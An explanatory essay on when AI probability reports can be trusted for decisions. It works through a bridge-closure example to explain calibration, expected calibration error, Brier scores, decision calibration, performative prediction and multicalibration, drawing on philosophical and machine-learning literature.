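# When can an AI's probabilities be taken at face value? Calibration standards for human decisions

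## What does it mean for an AI's probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days she gives a 60% chance of rain, on 10% of the days she gives a 10% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. The idea developed in meteorology and later spread to economics, psychology and machine learning.

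Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new kind of forecaster. Anyone can ask one how likely a factual claim is, get a figure like 8%, and then decide what to do about it. A model used this way is an AI fact-finder. Taking its number at face value means acting as if the reported probability were the true one, with no correction. Developers publish little that would help a user judge whether this is wise. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure. They present the review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and mention OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 as an exception.

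### When to close a bridge

For example, an AI fact-finder might use inspection records to estimate the probability p that a road bridge has a dangerous defect, and a board then decides whether to close the bridge. Closing a sound bridge causes a loss of 1 unit through detours and lost trade, while leaving a dangerous bridge open causes a loss of 19 units. A correct decision causes no extra loss.

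| | Dangerous defect | No dangerous defect |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 1 |
| Leave open | 19 | 0 |

Closing has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because the closure is needless only if there is no defect. Leaving the bridge open has an expected cost of 19 × p. Closing is therefore cheaper when

1 − p < 19p, that is, when p > 1/20.

This 5% is the board's decision threshold. At a report of 8%, closing the bridge costs 0.92 on average and keeping it open costs 1.52, so the board closes it even though it is very probably sound. At 4%, closing costs 0.96 and staying open costs 0.76, so the board keeps it open. For any pair of costs, the threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two costs. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives an everyday example. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and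 getting caught in the rain without one costs 0.9, it is worth taking one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

The AI supplied the 8% but no part of the threshold. The 1 and the 19 express how bad the board thinks a detour is compared with a collapse, and another board could choose different figures. A council with a low footbridge over a stream might judge a missed defect only four times as bad as a needless closure. Its threshold would be 1/5, so it would leave the footbridge open at the same 8%.

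### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science argued over this division of labour in the 1950s, but for scientists rather than AIs. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that its probability is high enough. That threshold depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Scientists therefore make value judgments simply by doing science. An AI that answered "the bridge is safe" would also have applied a threshold to its probability, and the board could not see whose costs that threshold reflects.

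Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning to reject the premise that scientists' job includes accepting hypotheses. He argued that if acceptance requires a judgment about how bad a mistake would be, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know which decisions will depend on them. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs a higher probability than a veterinarian about to inoculate a monkey, so a single verdict cannot suit both. The strictest standard anyone might need would be too strict for everybody with less at stake. If scientists report a probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each weigh it against how bad the possible mistakes would be in their own case.

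Rudner had anticipated this move and objected that a scientist who settles on a probability p has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that p is the right degree of confidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he ranked the objection among the most serious against his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability, and granted that such difficulties might be fatal.

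*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) raises an objection related to Rudner's. It argues that engineers make many value-laden choices when they build a predictive model, and that talk of "true probabilities" hides those choices because a model close to the truth would seem vindicated whatever they were. In the bridge case, someone had to decide which cracks count as dangerous and which old inspection records the AI should learn from. Jeffrey's proposal therefore does not remove all value judgments from the number, but it leaves the largest one, the 19 to 1, with people who answer for it and gives them a number they can compare with what engineers later find.

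### Comparing reports with outcomes

That comparison is a test of calibration. Write Y = 1 if the claim is true and Y = 0 if it is false. An AI fact-finder is calibrated if, for every value p that it reports,

P(Y = 1 | report = p) = p.

In words: among all the cases with a report of p, the claim is true in a share p of them. Suppose an AI has reported on 1,000 bridges, using only four different figures, and engineers have since examined every one. (The numbers are invented.)

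| Report | Bridges | Dangerous | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 42 | 7% | 5 points |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 points |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

Only the 10% reports are right. The averages don't reveal the errors in the others, because the mean report is 15.2% and 152 of the 1,000 bridges (15.2%) are dangerous. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid calls this agreement of averages overall calibration and treats it as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is clearly doing something wrong, but one who passes can still be poor, so Dawid goes on to stricter criteria.

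The board's threshold lies between the reported 2% and the observed 7%, so if the board took the 2% reports at face value, it would leave open 600 bridges that it ought to close, 42 of them dangerous. The error in the 80% reports is much larger but changes no decision. If all the reports had been calibrated, the board could have applied its threshold to them directly, as Gopalan and Hu prove.

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points for 40% and 80% lie below it and the point for 2% lies above, as happens when a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme at both ends.

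To get a single number out of the table, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06.

Real models report many different values, so researchers first sort the reports into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average report in each bin with the observed share. The result depends on the choice of bins, even without sampling error. Gopalan and Hu show how large this effect can be with a two-case example, adapted here to bridges. Suppose half the bridges are certainly dangerous, half are certainly sound, and an AI reports 50% for all of them. Its ECE is zero. If it instead reports 50.1% for the dangerous ones and 49.9% for the sound ones, no board would notice the change, but the ECE without bins rises to 0.499. With bins, the ECE is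 either zero or nearly one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

### The Brier score and sincere reports

ECE also does not measure how well an AI distinguishes dangerous bridges from sound ones. An AI that reported 15.2% for every one of the 1,000 bridges would have an ECE of zero, but its reports would not help the board decide which bridges to worry about. The Brier score does take this into account. It is the mean squared difference between report and outcome, so a report of 80% scores 0.04 if the bridge is dangerous and 0.64 if it is sound, and lower is better. The AI in the table is miscalibrated but scores about 0.109, better than the constant report's score of about 0.129, because it distinguishes between bridges. Since the Brier score reflects both calibration and how informative the reports are, a low score alone does not prove calibration.

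In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau complained that under existing scoring systems, forecasters could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by writing down what they thought would happen. He proposed his own score to try to remove this incentive and illustrated it with ten rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who said 30% every time, which was the actual share of rainy occasions. Brier's version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and his figures need to be halved to compare them with the modern form. The Bureau's forecasters did not accept the score immediately. Brier attributed much of their criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

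The score resists gaming for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports r. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only if r = q, so reporting anything above or below q makes the expected score worse. If the score instead used the absolute difference between report and outcome, its expected value would be q + r(1 − 2q), which is lowest at r = 0 for any belief below one half. A forecaster who thought a bridge 30% likely to be dangerous would then do best to report zero, and the board would leave the bridge open.

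A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states this condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every report P, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the forecaster believes Q. The rule is strictly proper if every report other than Q has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, so the choice between them matters.

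Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters "to be honest". That holds for a forecaster who is trying to score well. A language model whose training ended before the test gains nothing from a good score, so the Brier score measures its forecasts without encouraging honesty. An honest forecaster can also be poorly calibrated, because its beliefs can be mistaken.

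### The claim and the answer

The number in the bridge example is the probability that a claim is true, in this case that the bridge has a dangerous defect. Much of the research on language models instead measures the probability that the model's own answer is correct. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models four-option questions and asked each for a letter and the chance, from 0 to 100, that the letter was right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) calls this probability "confidence" and distinguishes it from "uncertainty", which is the spread of a model's beliefs over the possible answers and not a probability of being right.

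On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer can sometimes be converted into a probability for the claim being tested. If the model answers "no defect" with 92% confidence, the probability of a defect would be 8%. Even when this conversion is correct, the wording can mislead, because "92% sure that the bridge is sound" sounds like a reason to leave the bridge open, although an 8% chance of a defect is high enough that the board should close it.

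The conversion can also give the wrong probability. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 bridges, always with 96% confidence, and answers "defect" for 500 and "no defect" for the other 500. Engineers find that 490 of the "defect" answers and 470 of the "no defect" answers are correct. That makes 960 correct answers in 1,000, so the answer confidence is perfectly calibrated. But 30 of the 500 bridges with a "no defect" answer are dangerous, which is 6% rather than the 4% that the confidence implies. The board's threshold for closing a bridge lies between 4% and 6%, so a board that trusted the calibration result would wrongly leave all 500 of these bridges open. The calibration test counted both kinds of error together, but a missed defect and a false alarm have different consequences for the board.

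There is also evidence that models' confidence levels in competing answers don't sum to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions with four options and asked separately how confident they were in each option. Exactly one option was correct, so the four figures should have summed to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, and about 135% to 243% when it presented the option as a user's suggestion. These figures can't be used as probabilities that the options are correct, and subtracting one from 100% doesn't give a reliable probability that the option is wrong.

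*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to get both quantities at once. The models assigned a probability to every option, the researchers rescaled any set that did not sum to one, and the chosen option's probability served as the confidence. A reader with the full list can look up the probability of the claim that matters to them. Rescaling only corrects the sum, so the individual probabilities must still pass a calibration test.

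### What one bridge can show

Suppose the board closes a bridge because of a report of 8% and the engineers then find nothing wrong. The report may still have been excellent, because a single outcome can refute only a report of 0% or 100%. This is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe calibration as a property of a population of predictions.

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same bridge. Suppose 60 of 100 old bridges are dangerous and all 100 new ones are sound. One AI ignores age and reports a 30% chance of danger for all 200 bridges. Another reports 60% for each old bridge and 0% for each new one. Both are calibrated, although they disagree about every bridge. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about two forecasts of rain for one day, and see no contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

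Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an individual event "may be incorporated in many reference classes", which result in different probabilities. The old bridge also belongs to the classes of steel bridges, bridges over salt water and bridges with heavy lorry traffic. If the class is defined by every detail of the bridge, it contains only that bridge, with one outcome and no frequency to measure.

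More data of the same kind would not show whether a forecast gives the right probability for an individual case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Nobody could tell which world they were in from a record of rainy and dry days. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) gives a similar formal result. If no two cases are exactly alike, no test on a finite set of data can verify that a forecaster that doesn't use randomness is calibrated for each individual, unless the standard for calibration is trivially loose.

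How much the reference class problem should trouble the board is disputed. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that the problem undercuts any reading of a calibrated score as an individual's own probability. Anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up its frequency and wouldn't need calibration. *A Unifying Perspective* replies, in effect, that the reference class problem is not a problem. For a board that applies one policy to many bridges, the costs add up over the whole collection, and calibration describes frequencies in that collection. The owner of a single bridge has more reason to worry about the problem.

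Even she can contest the number. Roth and colleagues show that when two models disagree substantially over many cases, those cases contain a large group for which the models predict different average outcomes. Data on that group must then refute at least one of the models. For example, the AI that reports 30% for the old bridges has to be corrected, because the observed share among them is 60%. Each correction makes one model more accurate, and repeating the step quickly produces models that agree on almost every case. The procedure guarantees this agreement, but both models may still be wrong about her bridge when it stops.

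## When is it right to act on the number as if it were true?

If an AI's reports are calibrated, a decision maker with no other information cannot do better than to treat each report as the true probability. Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and any payoffs, so it holds no matter how bad she considers each possible mistake. The proof only requires sorting the cases into groups.

### Why calibrated reports can be trusted

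A rule based only on the AI's reports has to treat all the bridges reported at 8% alike. The average cost of closing them, or of leaving them open, depends only on the share that are dangerous, and calibration means that this share is 8%. The average costs are therefore the 0.92 and 1.52 that the board worked out from the report, and the action that looked cheaper is cheaper. The same is true at every other reported figure, so no other rule based only on the reports can have a lower total cost than trusting them.

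In symbols, let a*(p) be the cheapest action when the probability is p. If the reports are calibrated, then for every rule r that assigns an action to each report,

average cost of a*(p) ≤ average cost of r(p).

The guarantee does not depend on the board's costs being 1 and 19. It also holds for the council with the low footbridge, which can use the same reports with its threshold of 20%.

Miscalibrated reports, however, always lead some decision maker to the wrong action. Suppose the AI reports 30% for a group of bridges of which only 20% are dangerous. A council with a threshold of 25% would close them all when it should have left them open. It cannot make up the loss on other groups, because trusting the reports there can at most lead it to the best action for each group. Some threshold falls within any gap between a report and the observed share, so only calibrated reports carry the guarantee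 for every decision maker.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and adds a second, "no surprises", which means that the average loss the user calculates from the reports matches her actual average loss. The AI that assessed 1,000 bridges, and reported 2% where the observed share was 7%, meets neither guarantee. A board that trusted all its reports would expect to lose 488 units but would actually lose 1,088. It would have lost only 848 by closing every bridge without consulting the AI.

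The usual measure of such regret is swap regret, the most that a decision maker could have saved in hindsight by replacing one action with another wherever she took it. The board could have saved 240 units by closing all the bridges it left open, and nothing by keeping open the ones it closed, so its swap regret is 0.24 per bridge. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, credit Foster and Vohra (1997) with the theorem that reports are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever decision she faces.

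### Four conditions

The guarantee depends on four conditions. The user wants the lowest average loss, she knows nothing relevant beyond the report, her cases come from the population in which the reports are calibrated, and her decision does not affect whether the claim is true.

A board that wants the lowest average loss can still be cautious, because the theorem holds however bad the board considers a collapse to be. But the theorem fails if the total loss isn't the sum of the losses from each case. For example, two collapses in one winter might be far more than twice as bad as one if the county can only afford a single emergency repair. The board would then also need to know whether dangerous bridges come in clusters, which calibration doesn't measure.

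A similar problem arises when the forecast is an expected amount instead of a probability. An expected repair bill of £1 million could mean a certain bill of £1 million or a 10% chance of a £10 million bill, and a board with £2 million in reserve can't treat the two alike. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that nearly all the theory assumes losses are linear in the outcome. Investors who give extra weight to extreme losses don't fit that assumption.

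The theorem also compares only rules that use the AI's reported probability alone, so it is no reason for an inspector to ignore a fresh crack they have seen. And it gives no guarantee when a board uses an AI calibrated on motorway bridges to assess footbridges.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The board's decision to close a bridge doesn't change whether the bridge already has a dangerous defect, but it can change whether the bridge collapses within a year. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Such predictions can make themselves false or true, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

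Suppose an AI was trained on records of bridges that stayed open, and 8% of the bridges it gave an 8% chance of collapse did collapse. The board now closes every bridge given 8%, and without traffic almost none of them collapses. The AI's probabilities were right for bridges that stay open, which is what the board needed to know, but a calibration check at the end of the year would find them far too high. If the developers retrained the AI on the new records, it would learn that such bridges rarely collapse, and the board would reopen them. To avoid this, the board should ask how likely a bridge is to collapse if it stays open. That probability is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether the closed bridges would have collapsed if they had stayed open.

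Forecasts that make themselves true are more dangerous, because the harm they cause makes them look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But they are the patients who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, and the model distinguishes short from long survivors at least as well as before.

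A model's accuracy can also fall because using it benefits patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients at high risk, a successful treatment brings those patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, and the model ranks patients less well than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their simple setting this decline is a sign of benefit, so a hospital that withdrew the model because of it would be making a mistake.

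They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed anybody's outcome. This applies only to the outcome being forecast. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients, the centre could spare them the side effects by stopping it, and the survival forecasts would stay calibrated. An AI that reports on existing defects can likewise stay calibrated while the board's closures save lives.

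One response is to aim for forecasts that are calibrated after they have had their effect. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, and they give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a broad class of algorithms that keep learning as new data arrive, regardless of how the predictions affect the data.

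A stable forecast can still lead to bad results. Suppose a bank fails 90% of the time if an AI publishes a 90% chance of failure, because depositors rush to withdraw their money, and 5% of the time if the AI publishes 5%. Either forecast is correct once it is public, but publishing the first makes the bank far more likely to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) draws the same distinction between a stable predictor and an optimal one, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence. The face-value theorem takes the outcomes as given, so a depositor can use it to decide how to respond to a published forecast, but no one can use it to choose which forecast to publish.

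### What a wrong number costs

If the four conditions hold but the reports are miscalibrated, the harm depends on where the error falls. The table shows the average cost per bridge for the board with the 5% threshold.

| Report | True share | Board's action | Cost | Cost of best action | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | Leave open | 3.80 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| 4% | 6% | Leave open | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
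| 80% | 60% | Close | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If p is the report, q the true share and t the threshold, the avoidable loss is

20 × |q − t| if t lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise,

where 20 is the sum of the two costs. The 80% report causes no avoidable loss, but it still causes a surprise. The board expects needless closures to cost 0.2 per bridge and they cost 0.4, so it will have set aside too little money for detours.

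Hu and Wu (2024) turn this avoidable loss into a general measure in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For a given decision, they take the average amount a user would gain by acting on the observed share instead of the report. The calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for calibrated reports, and a low value means that nobody loses much by trusting the reports, whatever decision they face. CDL is difficult to estimate from a limited number of cases.

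The CDL always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Both extremes can occur, as two examples from Gopalan and Hu show, here with an ECE of 0.05:

- An AI always reports 50% for something that happens 55% of the time. A user whose threshold is just above 50% makes the worse choice every time and is right in 45% of cases instead of 55%. The avoidable loss is 0.10.
- An AI's reports are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five points too high. Whatever the user's threshold, only about one report in twenty is close enough to end up on the wrong side of it. The avoidable loss is at most about 0.003.

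*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the ECE as only a loose upper bound on what a decision maker can lose. The probabilities for the 1,000 bridges had an ECE of 0.06, and the board's costs ran from 0 to 19, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2 × 0.06 × 19 = 2.28 per bridge. The actual loss was 0.24 per bridge. A low ECE is therefore reassuring when the stakes are modest, but a high one doesn't show that a particular user is losing anything.

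### Calibration for a particular decision

If only some errors matter, a developer could try to remove only those. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines this weaker condition, called decision calibration, for a set of decisions, each with its own actions and losses. Forecasts meet it if users can correctly calculate their average loss from the forecasts, both for the decision rule that suits their own losses and for the rules that suit the other losses in the set.

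*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stronger version, which requires two checks for the bridge board. Among the bridges the board closes based on the reports, the average reported probability must equal the share that are dangerous. The same must hold among the bridges it leaves open. Errors within each group can cancel out.

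For example, suppose the AI reports 2% for 500 bridges, of which 30 are dangerous, and 4% for another 500, all of them sound. Neither figure is right. But the board leaves all 1,000 bridges open, the average report is 3%, and 3% of the bridges are dangerous, so the reports are decision calibrated for this board. The board's swap regret is zero, because leaving all the bridges open costs 570 and closing them all would cost 970. Decision calibration does not rule out every improvement, though. The board could reduce the cost to 470 by closing only the 500 bridges reported at 2%.

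But the board has no way of knowing about this one. If it knows only that the reports pass the two checks, the 30 dangerous bridges could just as well all be among those at 4%, and closing the others would then cost 1,070. Kiyani and colleagues prove that taking decision-calibrated forecasts at face value gives the best result in the worst case consistent with what the user knows. Here that means leaving every bridge open, which costs 570 wherever the 30 dangerous ones are, because only their number matters. The reports might be exactly right, and in that case no policy costs less than 570, so no policy can guarantee the board a lower cost. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that this conclusion still holds if the forecasts pass further calibration tests, and that one set of forecasts can serve many users if it passes the checks for each of them.

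The guarantee weakens gradually if the checks hold only approximately. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves an upper bound on swap regret proportional to the remaining error and to the number of available actions.

Decision calibration saves little work for a yes-or-no claim, because full calibration only requires comparing reports with outcomes along a single scale. It saves much more when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast for a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions is a list of seven probabilities. Even if each is a multiple of 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists, compared with 11 for a yes-or-no claim, and full calibration requires the right frequencies for every list the AI uses. The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues prove that for users who choose among a limited number of actions,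 the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that there is no computationally efficient general method for checking decision calibration, even for users with only two actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on skin images with a neural network that identified the right condition about 90% of the time. In their example, a hospital decides whether to treat each patient. When it used the original forecasts, its losses were generally much greater than it would have expected. The researchers then corrected the forecasts by repeatedly finding and removing the worst errors affecting decisions, after which expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was more accurate estimates of losses. The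 researchers warn that these results are averages over many patients and that the hospital cannot promise any one of them a low expected loss.

Their theory also shows that a model's calibrated confidence in its own answers is enough for a user who either accepts each answer or declines it for a fixed penalty, as long as every wrong answer is equally bad. A quiz contestant might be in that position, but the bridge board isn't.

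### What to do if the reports fall short

If the forecasts are not even decision calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues advise users to work out the least favourable probabilities consistent with whatever calibration does hold, and to act on those. These probabilities are sometimes easy to find. Suppose the board knows only that reports between 0 and 10% are right on average, and that their average is 4%. It should then treat every report in that range as 4% and leave open even a bridge with a report of 9%. If it knows only that the average over all bridges is right, it should ignore the individual reports and act on the average. For the 1,000 bridges, whose average was 15.2%, this means closing them all, which would lose the board 848 instead of the 1,088 it would lose by trusting the AI.

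This caution leads to worse results if the forecasts are better than the user assumes. In experiments with forecasts of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, the cautious policy did about 2% and 4% worse on ordinary test data than taking the forecasts at face value. It did about 5% and 7% better under conditions that the researchers designed to hurt users who trusted the forecasts.

A user may instead know roughly how large the errors can be. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, study this case for yes-or-no outcomes, and their opening example has the same 5% threshold and 19-to-1 stakes as the board's decision. They choose the threshold that minimizes the worst possible regret. Suppose no report is off by more than eight points. For a report r below 8%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to r + 8%. Closing the bridge then wastes at most 20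 × 0.05 = 1 unit, if the true share is zero. Leaving it open wastes up to 20 × (r + 0.08 − 0.05). These maximums are equal at r = 2%, so the board should lower its threshold from 5% to 2%.

If no report can be off by more than two percentage points, the threshold stays at 5%, because a report near 5% could be wrong by the same amount in either direction. If errors can reach ten points, the threshold drops to zero and the board closes everything. A limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) gives less protection than a limit on the error of every report, so it calls for more caution. If the ECE could be as high as 0.06, the recommended threshold falls to the bottom of the scale.

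Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The adjustment helped when the model was trained on few patients. It also helped patients who had suffered from a lack of oxygen, which the model did not take into account. The model was poorly calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds following it was worse than not using it. Allowing for an ECE of 0.2 removed almost all of this harm. But when the model was trained on more patients, assuming such large errors made decisions considerably worse. Basing the threshold on the largest error in any group of forecasts also often made decisions worse, even though the researchers used the model's actual errors on the test data. That error came mainly from the few high-risk patients, and allowing for it meant discarding useful forecasts for low-risk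 patients.

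## Does calibration on average hold for each kind of case?

Calibration on average can hide large errors in opposite directions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer security. The researchers had a language model answer exam questions, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. For 87 computer-security answers, the estimate was between 70% and 80%. These estimates averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the estimates looked well calibrated. The researchers then separated these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible.

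| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 17 | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 48 | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 65 | 74.7% |

The confidence figures imply about 26 right answers among the 34, nearly 9 too many, and about 40 among the 53, more than 7 too few. These errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by only about one answer.

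Suppose a network administrator loses 7 units by following a wrong answer and 3 by ignoring a right one, so her decision threshold is 70%. If she takes the estimates at face value, she follows all 87 answers and loses 154 units on the 22 wrong ones. If she instead ignores the 34 answers whose reasoning wavered, she loses 35 units on the 5 wrong answers she still follows and 51 on the 17 right ones she ignores, for a total of 86.

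Thirty-four answers is a small sample, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration. But they found the same pattern in all six topics for which they plotted answers with initial confidence above 90%. Even after a correction for overall calibration, confidence was too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't.

### Calibration within groups

Subgroup calibration is calibration within a named kind of case. An AI's reports are calibrated within a group g if, for every value p that it reports,

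P(Y = 1 | report = p, case in g) = p.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen list, even where the groups overlap. How much it helps depends on which groups are listed. Fedorova and colleagues had already multicalibrated the computer-security estimates, but they grouped them only by topic. They had no group for answers whose reasoning wavered, so multicalibration didn't correct the error in those answers.

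If the groups don't overlap, a developer can calibrate each one separately. Overlapping groups are harder, because correcting one changes the reports in another. The usual algorithm finds the worst error in past cases with known outcomes, corrects it and repeats. Suppose an AI reports a 30% chance of a dangerous defect for each of 400 bridges. There are 100 bridges of each kind, and this table shows the share of each kind that are dangerous.

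| | Coastal | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% |
| New | 20% | 0% |

In total, 120 of the 400 bridges (30%) are dangerous, so the reports are calibrated on average. The developer's list has three groups: all bridges, old bridges and coastal bridges. The algorithm scores each combination of a group and a reported value by multiplying the fraction of all bridges that fall in it by the square of the gap between the reported probability and the fraction of those bridges that are dangerous. Old bridges reported at 30% score 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02, and coastal ones score 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005. The old bridges score higher, so the algorithm starts with them and changes their report to 50%.

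| Round | Bridges corrected | Report before | Report after | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.2100 |
| 1 | Old, at 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.1900 |
| 2 | All still at 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.1700 |
| 3 | Coastal, at 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.1675 |
| 4 | Coastal, at 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.1650 |
| 5 | Old, still at 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.1625 |
| 6 | All still at 10% | 10% | 0% | 0.1600 |

After round 2, the reports are right on average for old bridges. Rounds 3 and 4 then remove the coastal bridges from the averages, so the inland bridges need their own correction. Each round lowers the Brier score by exactly the product the algorithm used to choose the correction. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

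Developers normally choose a tolerance, α, and stop once the average squared gap between report and observed share in each group is no larger than α divided by the group's share of all cases. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) show in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that this takes fewer than 4/α² rounds. With α = 0.01, the algorithm would stop after round 2 in the bridge example, and the reports for coastal bridges would still be ten points too low.

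This form of tolerance allows larger gaps for smaller groups. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up half of all cases can have a typical gap of about 4.5 points, but a group that makes up 1% can have one of about 32 points. A standard meant to protect a small group should therefore limit that group's own error.

Adding a group can make the reports less accurate. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common kinds of answer are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and the initial reports are 20%, 80% and 20%. With a single group containing the first two kinds, the algorithm arrives at 100%, 0% and 20%. If the developer adds a group containing all the answers, the largest available correction moves both 20% reports to 80%. With the example's loose tolerance, the algorithm stops there, with all three reports at 80%, which is further from the truth overall than the result with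 the single group.

### Results for language models

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' confidence in 2024. They pointed out that a model could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two combined. Questions to a chatbot don't come with ready-made groups, as demographic data usually do, so they made groups by clustering similar questions and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

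*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) instead divided questions and answers into non-overlapping groups, and reported that calibration within them improved by about 10–40%. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) examined individual claims in model-written biographies. Standard methods gave good calibration over all the claims but not within demographic groups, such as texts about women. Using the groups in the correction improved calibration both within them and overall.

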